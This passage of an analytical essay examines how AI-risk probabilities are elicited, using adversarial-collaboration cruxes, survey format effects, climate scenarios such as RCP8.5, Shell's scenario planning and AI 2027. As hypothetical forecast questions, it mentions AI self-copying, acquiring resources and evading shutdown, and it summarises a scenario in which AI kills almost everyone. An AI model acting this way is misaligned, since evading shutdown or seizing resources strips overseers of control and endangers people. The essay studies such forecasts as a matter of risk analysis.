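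Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and by the end each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had missed one, the concerned group's argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out, so the two sides had started from opposite lists of premises, like those discussed earlier.

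The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%. The concerned group's median was about 30 times the sceptics' on this question, compared with about 200 times for existential catastrophe. That gap is still huge, so the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

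### How to measure a crux

The project mainly aimed to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. They turned 33 into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each and spent about an hour on each of four others.

For each question, forecasters gave the chance that the answer would be yes (C) and the chance of an existential catastrophe (U) if it was. The researchers didn't ask for the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no, because they could work it out from the law of total probability:

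P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

The researchers give the example of a forecaster called Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happened, she would put the risk at 28%. Her estimate if no AI does this must therefore be (20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 = 15.7%. This calculation requires her unconditional 20%. Without it, the researchers would have had to ask Alice another question about every crux.

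They then calculated how much Alice should expect to learn from the answer. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, someone with probability p expects a score of

H(p) = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where lower is better. At 20%, Alice expects 0.500. If she first learns the answer about the self-copying AI, she expects 0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%) = 0.490. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would bring her score to zero, so this crux is worth about 2% as much to her as the oracle. This method gives little credit to a shocking event that the forecaster thinks will almost certainly not happen.

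The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned participants' question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, would say by 2030 that they had halved their own p(doom). If so, the median concerned participant would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. The sceptics' question was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median probability of extinction by AI to at least 5%, which would take the median sceptic from 0.1% to 1%. The question about alignment researchers was 2.4% as informative as the oracle for the median concerned participant, and the question about superforecasters was 1.2% as informative as the oracle for the median sceptic.

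It can be reasonable to follow people whose judgement you trust, since they would presumably have a reason for changing their minds. But these cruxes leave that reason out, so the disagreement becomes one about whom to believe, which an outsider will find hard to resolve.

Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. It made no difference to the median person in either group whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require developers to test AI systems before releasing them.

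### Questions that would bring people together

Two people can learn a lot from the answer to a question and still disagree as much as before, so the researchers also paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and compared their forecasts. The best question for reducing disagreement within pairs was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

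The report illustrates this with a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Chance of such a finding | Risk now | Risk if found | Risk if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The two sides' probabilities of catastrophe start 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap grows to about 30 points if METR finds these abilities and shrinks to about 19 if it doesn't. The researchers combined the two sides' forecasts into a 22% chance of a finding, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the logarithmic measure they used for ranking, the question removed 5.35% of the disagreement.

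The best crux would bring the two closer mainly because Yael would worry less if nothing happened. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a positive finding, going from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance. The sceptics generally wanted to see dangerous behaviour before they worried, while the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments.

News can also widen disagreement, and the question about the five alignment researchers did this most. Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers became less worried and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, the expected gap between them grew from 30 points to about 33.

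No single question that settles by 2030 explained much of the disagreement. This may be partly because 2030 is so long before 2100. The sceptics also started with such low probabilities that they couldn't expect large increases without contradicting themselves. For example, someone at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%. Several surprises together might have had a larger effect, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

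### Conditional trees

A conditional tree is a way to ask about combinations. The institute's project of that name used AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities that would be as informative as possible about AI risk. The tree starts with a question such as METR's. Each answer leads to a branch, where forecasters can consider the question that would be most informative in that situation.

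Suppose Yael adds an international treaty to her tree. If METR finds dangerous abilities, she thinks there is a 40% chance of a treaty and would put the risk at 15.5% with one. Her overall risk on that branch is 30.5%, so she must put it at 40.5% without a treaty. If METR finds nothing, she doesn't think a treaty would matter and leaves her risk on that branch at 19.4%.

| Path | Chance of path | Risk on path | Contribution to total |
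|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds dangerous abilities, treaty | 12.6% | 15.5% | 2.0 points |
| METR finds dangerous abilities, no treaty | 18.9% | 40.5% | 7.7 points |
| METR finds nothing | 68.5% | 19.4% | 13.3 points |
| Total | 100% | | 22.9% |

A tree shows that Yael cares about a treaty only after a bad finding, which a list of separate cruxes would miss. It also shows that more than half of her total comes from futures in which METR finds nothing, so someone who wanted to change her mind would have to ask what she fears in those futures.

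Blake could draw the same tree with different numbers, and comparing the two would show where they disagree. But people need some reason to think they disagree before they do all this work, and they can see one in a few seconds by comparing their totals of 0.2% and 22.9%.

### Disagreement about dates

The researchers learned more about the disagreement by asking about later centuries and less extreme outcomes. Their survey on the long-term effects of AI, which a participant had suggested, included extinction, the loss of half the population and a fall in average life satisfaction below four out of ten. The table gives each group's median probability that AI causes at least one of these outcomes.

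| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median.)

The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, against the concerned group's 40%. Someone who heard only the sceptics' 0.12% might wrongly think they expected AI to go well. They also gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group did (4% against 2%) that people's misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100. One sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high.

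Nobody has shown that they can forecast the year 3000, and someone with no idea when an event will happen might spread its probability over many centuries. The agreement also depends on counting misery and extinction together. But the survey does explain part of the gap, because a forecast with a 2100 deadline leaves out a catastrophe in 2101 even though it would include the same catastrophe two years earlier.

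The groups gave similar chances of "powerful AI" by 2100, with the sceptics at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. The organisers defined this as AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the groups disagreed widely about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

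Some sceptics expected the last few per cent of tasks to keep needing people, as happened for a long time with self-driving cars. They also thought AI would need much better robots to gain control of physical resources. The sceptics' median probability that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. To learn this, the organisers had to ask what people expected to happen after powerful AI was developed. The question about powerful AI was already carefully defined, so better wording wouldn't have revealed it.

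### Percentages, odds and outcomes

Sometimes the problem is clearly the wording. The concerned group's figure was 25%. A journalist could make Christiano look more worried than the group by quoting his 2023 figure of up to 50% for "doom", or less worried by quoting his 10 to 20% for a deadly takeover. Giving a separate probability for each outcome solves that problem without making any of the probabilities conditional.

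The format of the answer can have a much larger effect. The tournament's organisers asked 912 American college graduates about the same risks, and the median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, they asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X", after giving them examples such as the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction by any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is about 600,000 times lower than 2%.

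Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it looks like the smallest ordinary percentage. The same probability written as 1 in 100 looks large next to an example with odds of 1 in 300,000. But the survey changed both the format and the examples, so either the use of odds or the new examples could have caused the fall in estimates. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute disagreed about which mattered more. One proposed showing some people percentages with examples of very rare events, and others odds with examples of common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

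The answer format affected the comparison between risks much less than it affected the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in odds. A government might still learn from a poll like this whether the public considers AI a large part of the danger, but not how large the public thinks the danger is.

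Other polls of the public are hard to interpret for the same reason. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Someone summarising that poll could describe the typical American as very worried or hardly worried, depending on which figure they used.

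Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to format because they think about probabilities more often and many had considered AI risk before, as an employee of the institute argued in the comments. A critic replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could change the experts' 3% a great deal. The experiment needed to settle this is cheap and should be run before anyone reads much into the difference between 0.4% and 3%.

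### Conditional questions can hide disagreement too

People can misread a conditional question in all of these ways, and they can also disagree about what the condition implies. Participants in the 2023 project estimated the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten thought this growth would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one and four no change, and members of both groups disagreed among themselves. Some took such growth as evidence that people had learned to control very capable AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI had arrived.

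Rosenberg and colleagues also found that their questions didn't specify whether participants should estimate how much an event would itself change the risk or what it would reveal about the world. Most participants seemed to do the latter, so their answers can't show whether they thought, for example, that new AI regulation would help.

Even a small change in a question could affect the answer. The organisers asked for the risk if AI caused two deadly incidents by 2030, with the second killing more people than the first. The concerned group's median was 37% in the quick version, well above their usual 25%, but fell below it to 17% in a version with more detailed rules that they spent an hour on. Medians of 11 people can move a lot by chance.

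Careful definitions would remove some of this confusion, but they don't show how much evidence someone has. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. It uses the answers to calculate belief, which is the support for the catastrophe, and plausibility, which is 100% minus the support against it. Suppose one person has 8% support for a catastrophe and 88% against, which gives a belief of 8% and a plausibility of 12%. Another has 2% support and 30% against, which gives 2% and 70%. Both might say "10%" if asked for a single number, though the second has much less evidence. The same two people could just as easily give the same conditional estimate, so this isn't a reason to prefer conditional estimates to p(doom).

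People may also use a number to express something other than a forecast. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Only the factual and causal premises should affect the probability of a well-defined event. If two people disagree about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity, their probabilities of "doom" will partly reflect that moral disagreement. Adding a condition, such as "if nobody slows down", doesn't remove it from their answers, but asking about the death of every human does.

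Averaging over scenarios is the only way of hiding disagreement that is unique to unconditional numbers. It made Anna and Carla seem to agree, and no definition of the outcome would have revealed how they differed.

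## What happens when scenarios are published without probabilities

Climate scientists have published scenarios without probabilities for a quarter of a century. Their experience gives some idea of what would happen if people who worry about AI did the same.

### Forty futures and no odds

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Six modelling teams built them from four storylines about how the world might develop. The IPCC called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". It preferred scenarios to forecasts because it thought some of the systems that drive emissions were inherently unpredictable.

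In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities, arguing that people must assess how likely warming is before they can combat it. If experts don't give odds, he warned, officials will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control common biases in judgement.

Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of trying to guess the most likely one. Better measurements can improve estimates of a natural quantity, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side of the argument as a claim about "deep uncertainty",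 in which experts don't know or don't agree on how the system works, so any probabilities they give may misrepresent how uncertain they are.

Some users supplied their own weights almost at once. In 2001, climate modellers who wanted a probability range for future warming gave 35 of the scenarios equal weight, because the IPCC had given them no basis for other weights. Equal weighting makes the result depend on how many versions of each storyline researchers happened to produce, so it isn't neutral. If a set contains three high-emission scenarios and one low-emission scenario, high emissions get a 75% chance. Adding two more low-emission scenarios reduces that to 50%, although nobody has learned anything about the future.

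### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The best-known misunderstanding concerns RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that modellers adopted in the early 2010s. The 8.5 is the change in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. The pathway assumed no climate policy and a fivefold increase in coal use. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck* that its developers meant it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. But some researchers called it "business as usual", as though it were the likely result of doing nothing. Detlef van Vuuren, who helped develop the pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was always a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

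"90th percentile" means that about a tenth of the published no-policy scenarios had higher emissions. It isn't a probability, because modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are.

In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this use of RCP8.5 in Nature. Like Schneider, they said that publishing scenarios without at least a verbal probability encourages users to assign their own. They thought that treating the worst case as probable could make people defeatist and lead them to overestimate the cost of acting. In a chart, they labelled RCP8.5's successor "highly unlikely" and emissions under current policies, which would lead to about 3°C of warming, "likely". The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, summarises the dispute that followed.

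Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied that scenarios are planning tools, not predictions, and that nobody has a way to quantify their likelihood. They pointed out that RCP8.5 was within 1% of actual cumulative carbon dioxide emissions so far, and recommended it for planning to the middle of the century. Yet they needed a probability to explain why planners should take the pathway seriously, and cited a study that gave emissions a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100.

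The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, said he was happy to stop using "business as usual" but didn't consider the change very substantive. Whatever a scenario is called, planners still need to know whether it is likely or unlikely. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium suggests that emergency planners may want RCP8.5 because they prepare for unlikely disasters, while other planners may prefer more likely scenarios.

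### Plausible, but how likely?

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published by Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues in April 2026, describes the design of the seven climate scenarios that will replace these pathways. The modellers consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor no longer plausible, because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. They don't give the new scenarios probabilities, because doing so would require subjective judgements that other researchers don't widely share.

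The CMIP7 scenario designers require every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they acknowledge that plausibility is also a subjective judgement. They also expect readers to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the ones in between. So they have made some rough judgements about probability and left the finer ones to other people. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) warns readers that the medium scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, isn't meant as the most likely one. Many will probably treat it that way anyway, because it is in the middle and continues from the present.

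The new set also drops the scenario with no climate policy. As with AI, a future in which nobody responds to the danger is hard to define once people have begun responding.

In May 2026 Donald Trump responded to the change by writing that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and it doesn't produce the scenarios. A scenario that its developers consider improbable isn't refuted when it fails to happen. That defence would have been easier to make if the developers had published a low probability in 2011, though Trump would probably have made the same claim anyway.

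Without probabilities, it is also hard to say how much climate policy has achieved. RCP8.5 led to about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, and the new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, think it is a mistake to credit policy and technology with the whole 1.7°C difference, because the world was probably never heading for RCP8.5. They compare the medium scenario with the average of the published no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C, and get an improvement of 0.7°C. Averaging the old scenarios amounts to weighting them after the fact, and they say nobody can know the true baseline.

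Climate scientists do publish probabilities within each scenario. In the medium one, Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of at least 4°C of warming by 2100 at about 2%. Suppose the chance is 15% in the high scenario, which would fit the range of warming they give for it. If a coastal city's engineers consider only these two scenarios and give the high one a 10% chance, the total risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%. If they give the high one a 50% chance, the total is 8.5%. Both totals use the same climate physics and differ only in the probability of the high scenario, which is a political forecast the engineers have to make themselves.

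Experts asked for probabilities when RCP8.5 came out in 2011 might have given very high emissions far too much weight, because global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost half. The misuse of RCP8.5 is evidence that readers judge likelihood badly when scenarios come without probabilities, but not that probabilities would have prevented the misuse, since nobody can rerun the last 25 years with them attached. Researchers who didn't notice that RCP8.5 came from the top of the range might not have noticed a probability either.

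The comparison with AI has other limits. Scientists measure emissions every year and can drop a scenario when the world moves away from it, as they did with RCP8.5. No measurement shows so directly whether the world is on course to lose control of AI. Climate scenarios also differ little in the warming they produce over the next two decades, so planners have time to find out which one they are in. Some AI scenarios reach catastrophe within five years. Climate scientists can also calculate how much warming a given path of emissions would cause. AI forecasters have no such model, so they have to guess how likely catastrophe is in each scenario as well as how likely each scenario is.

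### What Shell wanted from scenarios

Business planners defend scenarios differently, arguing that a good one changes how people think, whether or not it comes true. The usual example is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, where Pierre Wack ran the scenario team in the 1970s. *Harvard Business Review* wrote decades later, in an article on Shell's methods, that the company's scenario planning had never really been about predicting the future.

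Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, says that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so managers learn to trust forecasts that then fail just when the world changes. But Shell's managers couldn't see what to do with Wack's own first scenarios, which combined obvious uncertainties, such as high or low economic growth, with different oil prices.

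He then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia, for example, could earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. He concluded that the old pattern of plentiful oil and steady expansion couldn't last. In September 1972 he presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted around 1975. In the B family, the world somehow found enough oil. Wack included the B family mainly to show managers how much they were taking for granted.

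One of the B scenarios required what he called three miracles. Oil companies had to find huge reserves almost everywhere, producing countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident could interrupt supply while there was no spare capacity. Shell's geologists gave each oil region a 30% chance of having the necessary reserves. If there were three such regions and their chances were independent, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%.

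Likelihood was essential to Wack's method even though he didn't want a forecast. He called the A family the most likely outcome, and used the improbability of the three miracles to persuade managers to give up their old assumptions. By 1973 he considered the disruption certain and only its timing and size uncertain, which is a more confident forecast than almost anyone makes about AI.

Some of Wack's work at Shell required no probabilities. Shell asked its refining and marketing companies to test their existing strategies against two of the A scenarios. Wack also wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late, to see how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. Suppose that putting off a refinery would cost $50 million if the shock came late, and building it would waste $400 million if the shock came on time. Putting it off is better on average if the chance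 of the shock coming on time is above 50 / 450, or about 11%. Managers can work out that threshold from the scenarios, and then they only have to judge whether the real chance is higher or lower.

Yet even at Shell, no more than a third of the critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenario presentations. Wack responded by designing scenarios around managers' own concerns, but he says some weren't convinced until the October 1973 oil embargo. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Shell's later scenarios may have been less farsighted, but they had more influence because senior leaders felt they owned them. Getting managers to use the scenarios also took training and a new planning system.

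Wack is persuasive about how managers think, but his account is weak evidence that scenarios work. He was describing his own team's success, and a company whose scenarios had prepared it for the wrong crisis would have had less reason to publish anything about them.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Detailed scenarios help people take a possibility seriously, but can also lead them to overestimate its probability. Philip Tetlock tested this in experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might secede, and to judge how likely the various outcomes were. As they imagined each possibility in more detail, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

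The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but the open-mindedness that usually helped them seems to have made it easier for them to believe several incompatible stories at once.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already proposed an explanation, called support theory, in 1994. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and that a description seems more likely when it brings more evidence or more examples to mind. If s(A) is the support a person finds for A, and s(B) the support for the alternative, then the judged probability of A is

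P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Suppose someone considers three futures for AI: progress stalls, AI makes everyone richer, or people lose control of it. At first each future has a support of 1, so when the person compares it with the other two, they give it a probability of 1 / (1 + 2), or one third, and the total is 100%. Then they read a vivid story about each future in turn. The story doubles the support for the future they are judging to 2, but "one of the other two" remains a vague phrase with a support of 2. They therefore give each future 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%, and the three add up to 150%.

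Someone who reads the three scenarios without probabilities may come away believing that each is about as likely as not. Anyone who has to write down a probability for each will notice that the total is too high. Someone who reads only the scenario about losing control has no total to check.

The first, vaguer judgement may also have been wrong. People who have pictured only one way for AI to kill everyone may have underestimated the danger, and a detailed scenario can show them another way. If the probabilities total 150%, at least one of them is too high, but the total doesn't show which.

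### AI 2027

The most widely read AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander helped write it. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research in 2027. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and its AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, developers slow down and keep control of the AI, though a very small group of people ends up holding power.

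The authors chose 2027 because, when they published, Kokotajlo thought it the most likely year for AI to start rapidly improving itself. His median, the date he thought this was as likely to happen before as after, was 2028, and his colleagues' medians were later. Alexander told his blog readers to treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, not the group's central estimate.

The most likely year can be much earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that rapid self-improvement begins in each period.

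| When it begins | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 12% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year, and the median is 2030. The title "AI 2027" gives only one date, and many readers took it as a prediction. When the group published later estimates at the end of 2025, some news reports described them as postponing doom. The group responded with a post setting out what its members had believed at each stage, and said they had never been confident about 2027.

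They had explained most of this when they published, so they hadn't hidden their uncertainty. But as with RCP8.5, a scenario from the faster or higher end of the range became the one everybody knew, and people repeated it without explaining where it stood in that range. A probability in the first paragraph might have prevented this better than one on a blog.

A date also doesn't show which ending is likelier. Two readers could agree completely about 2027 while one gives the deadly ending 5% and the other gives it 70%. The story shows far better than Alexander's 20% how he and his colleagues think a catastrophe could happen. Readers can object, for example, that a company wouldn't hand its research over to AI so quickly.

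### An official set of AI scenarios

Governments have mostly followed the climate scientists. In *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, describes four futures it considers plausible, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates.

Scenarios without probabilities are useful to a ministry that wants to know whether its plans would survive a surprise. Officials can ask how a proposed AI law would work in each of the four futures, as Shell's managers did with their strategies. If the law would do some good in all of them at little cost, officials don't need to decide which future is most likely. Different departments can also use the scenarios as a shared vocabulary. Wack valued this most, once Shell's companies around the world all knew what he meant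 by "the rapids".

A scenario without a probability is less useful when a plan suits one future and wastes money in another. Suppose an emergency programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AI progress accelerates, but do nothing otherwise. The programme is worth funding if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. If a report only calls acceleration "plausible", that could mean 3% or 40%, so whoever writes the budget has to judge whether the chance is high enough, perhaps without thinking of that judgement as a forecast.
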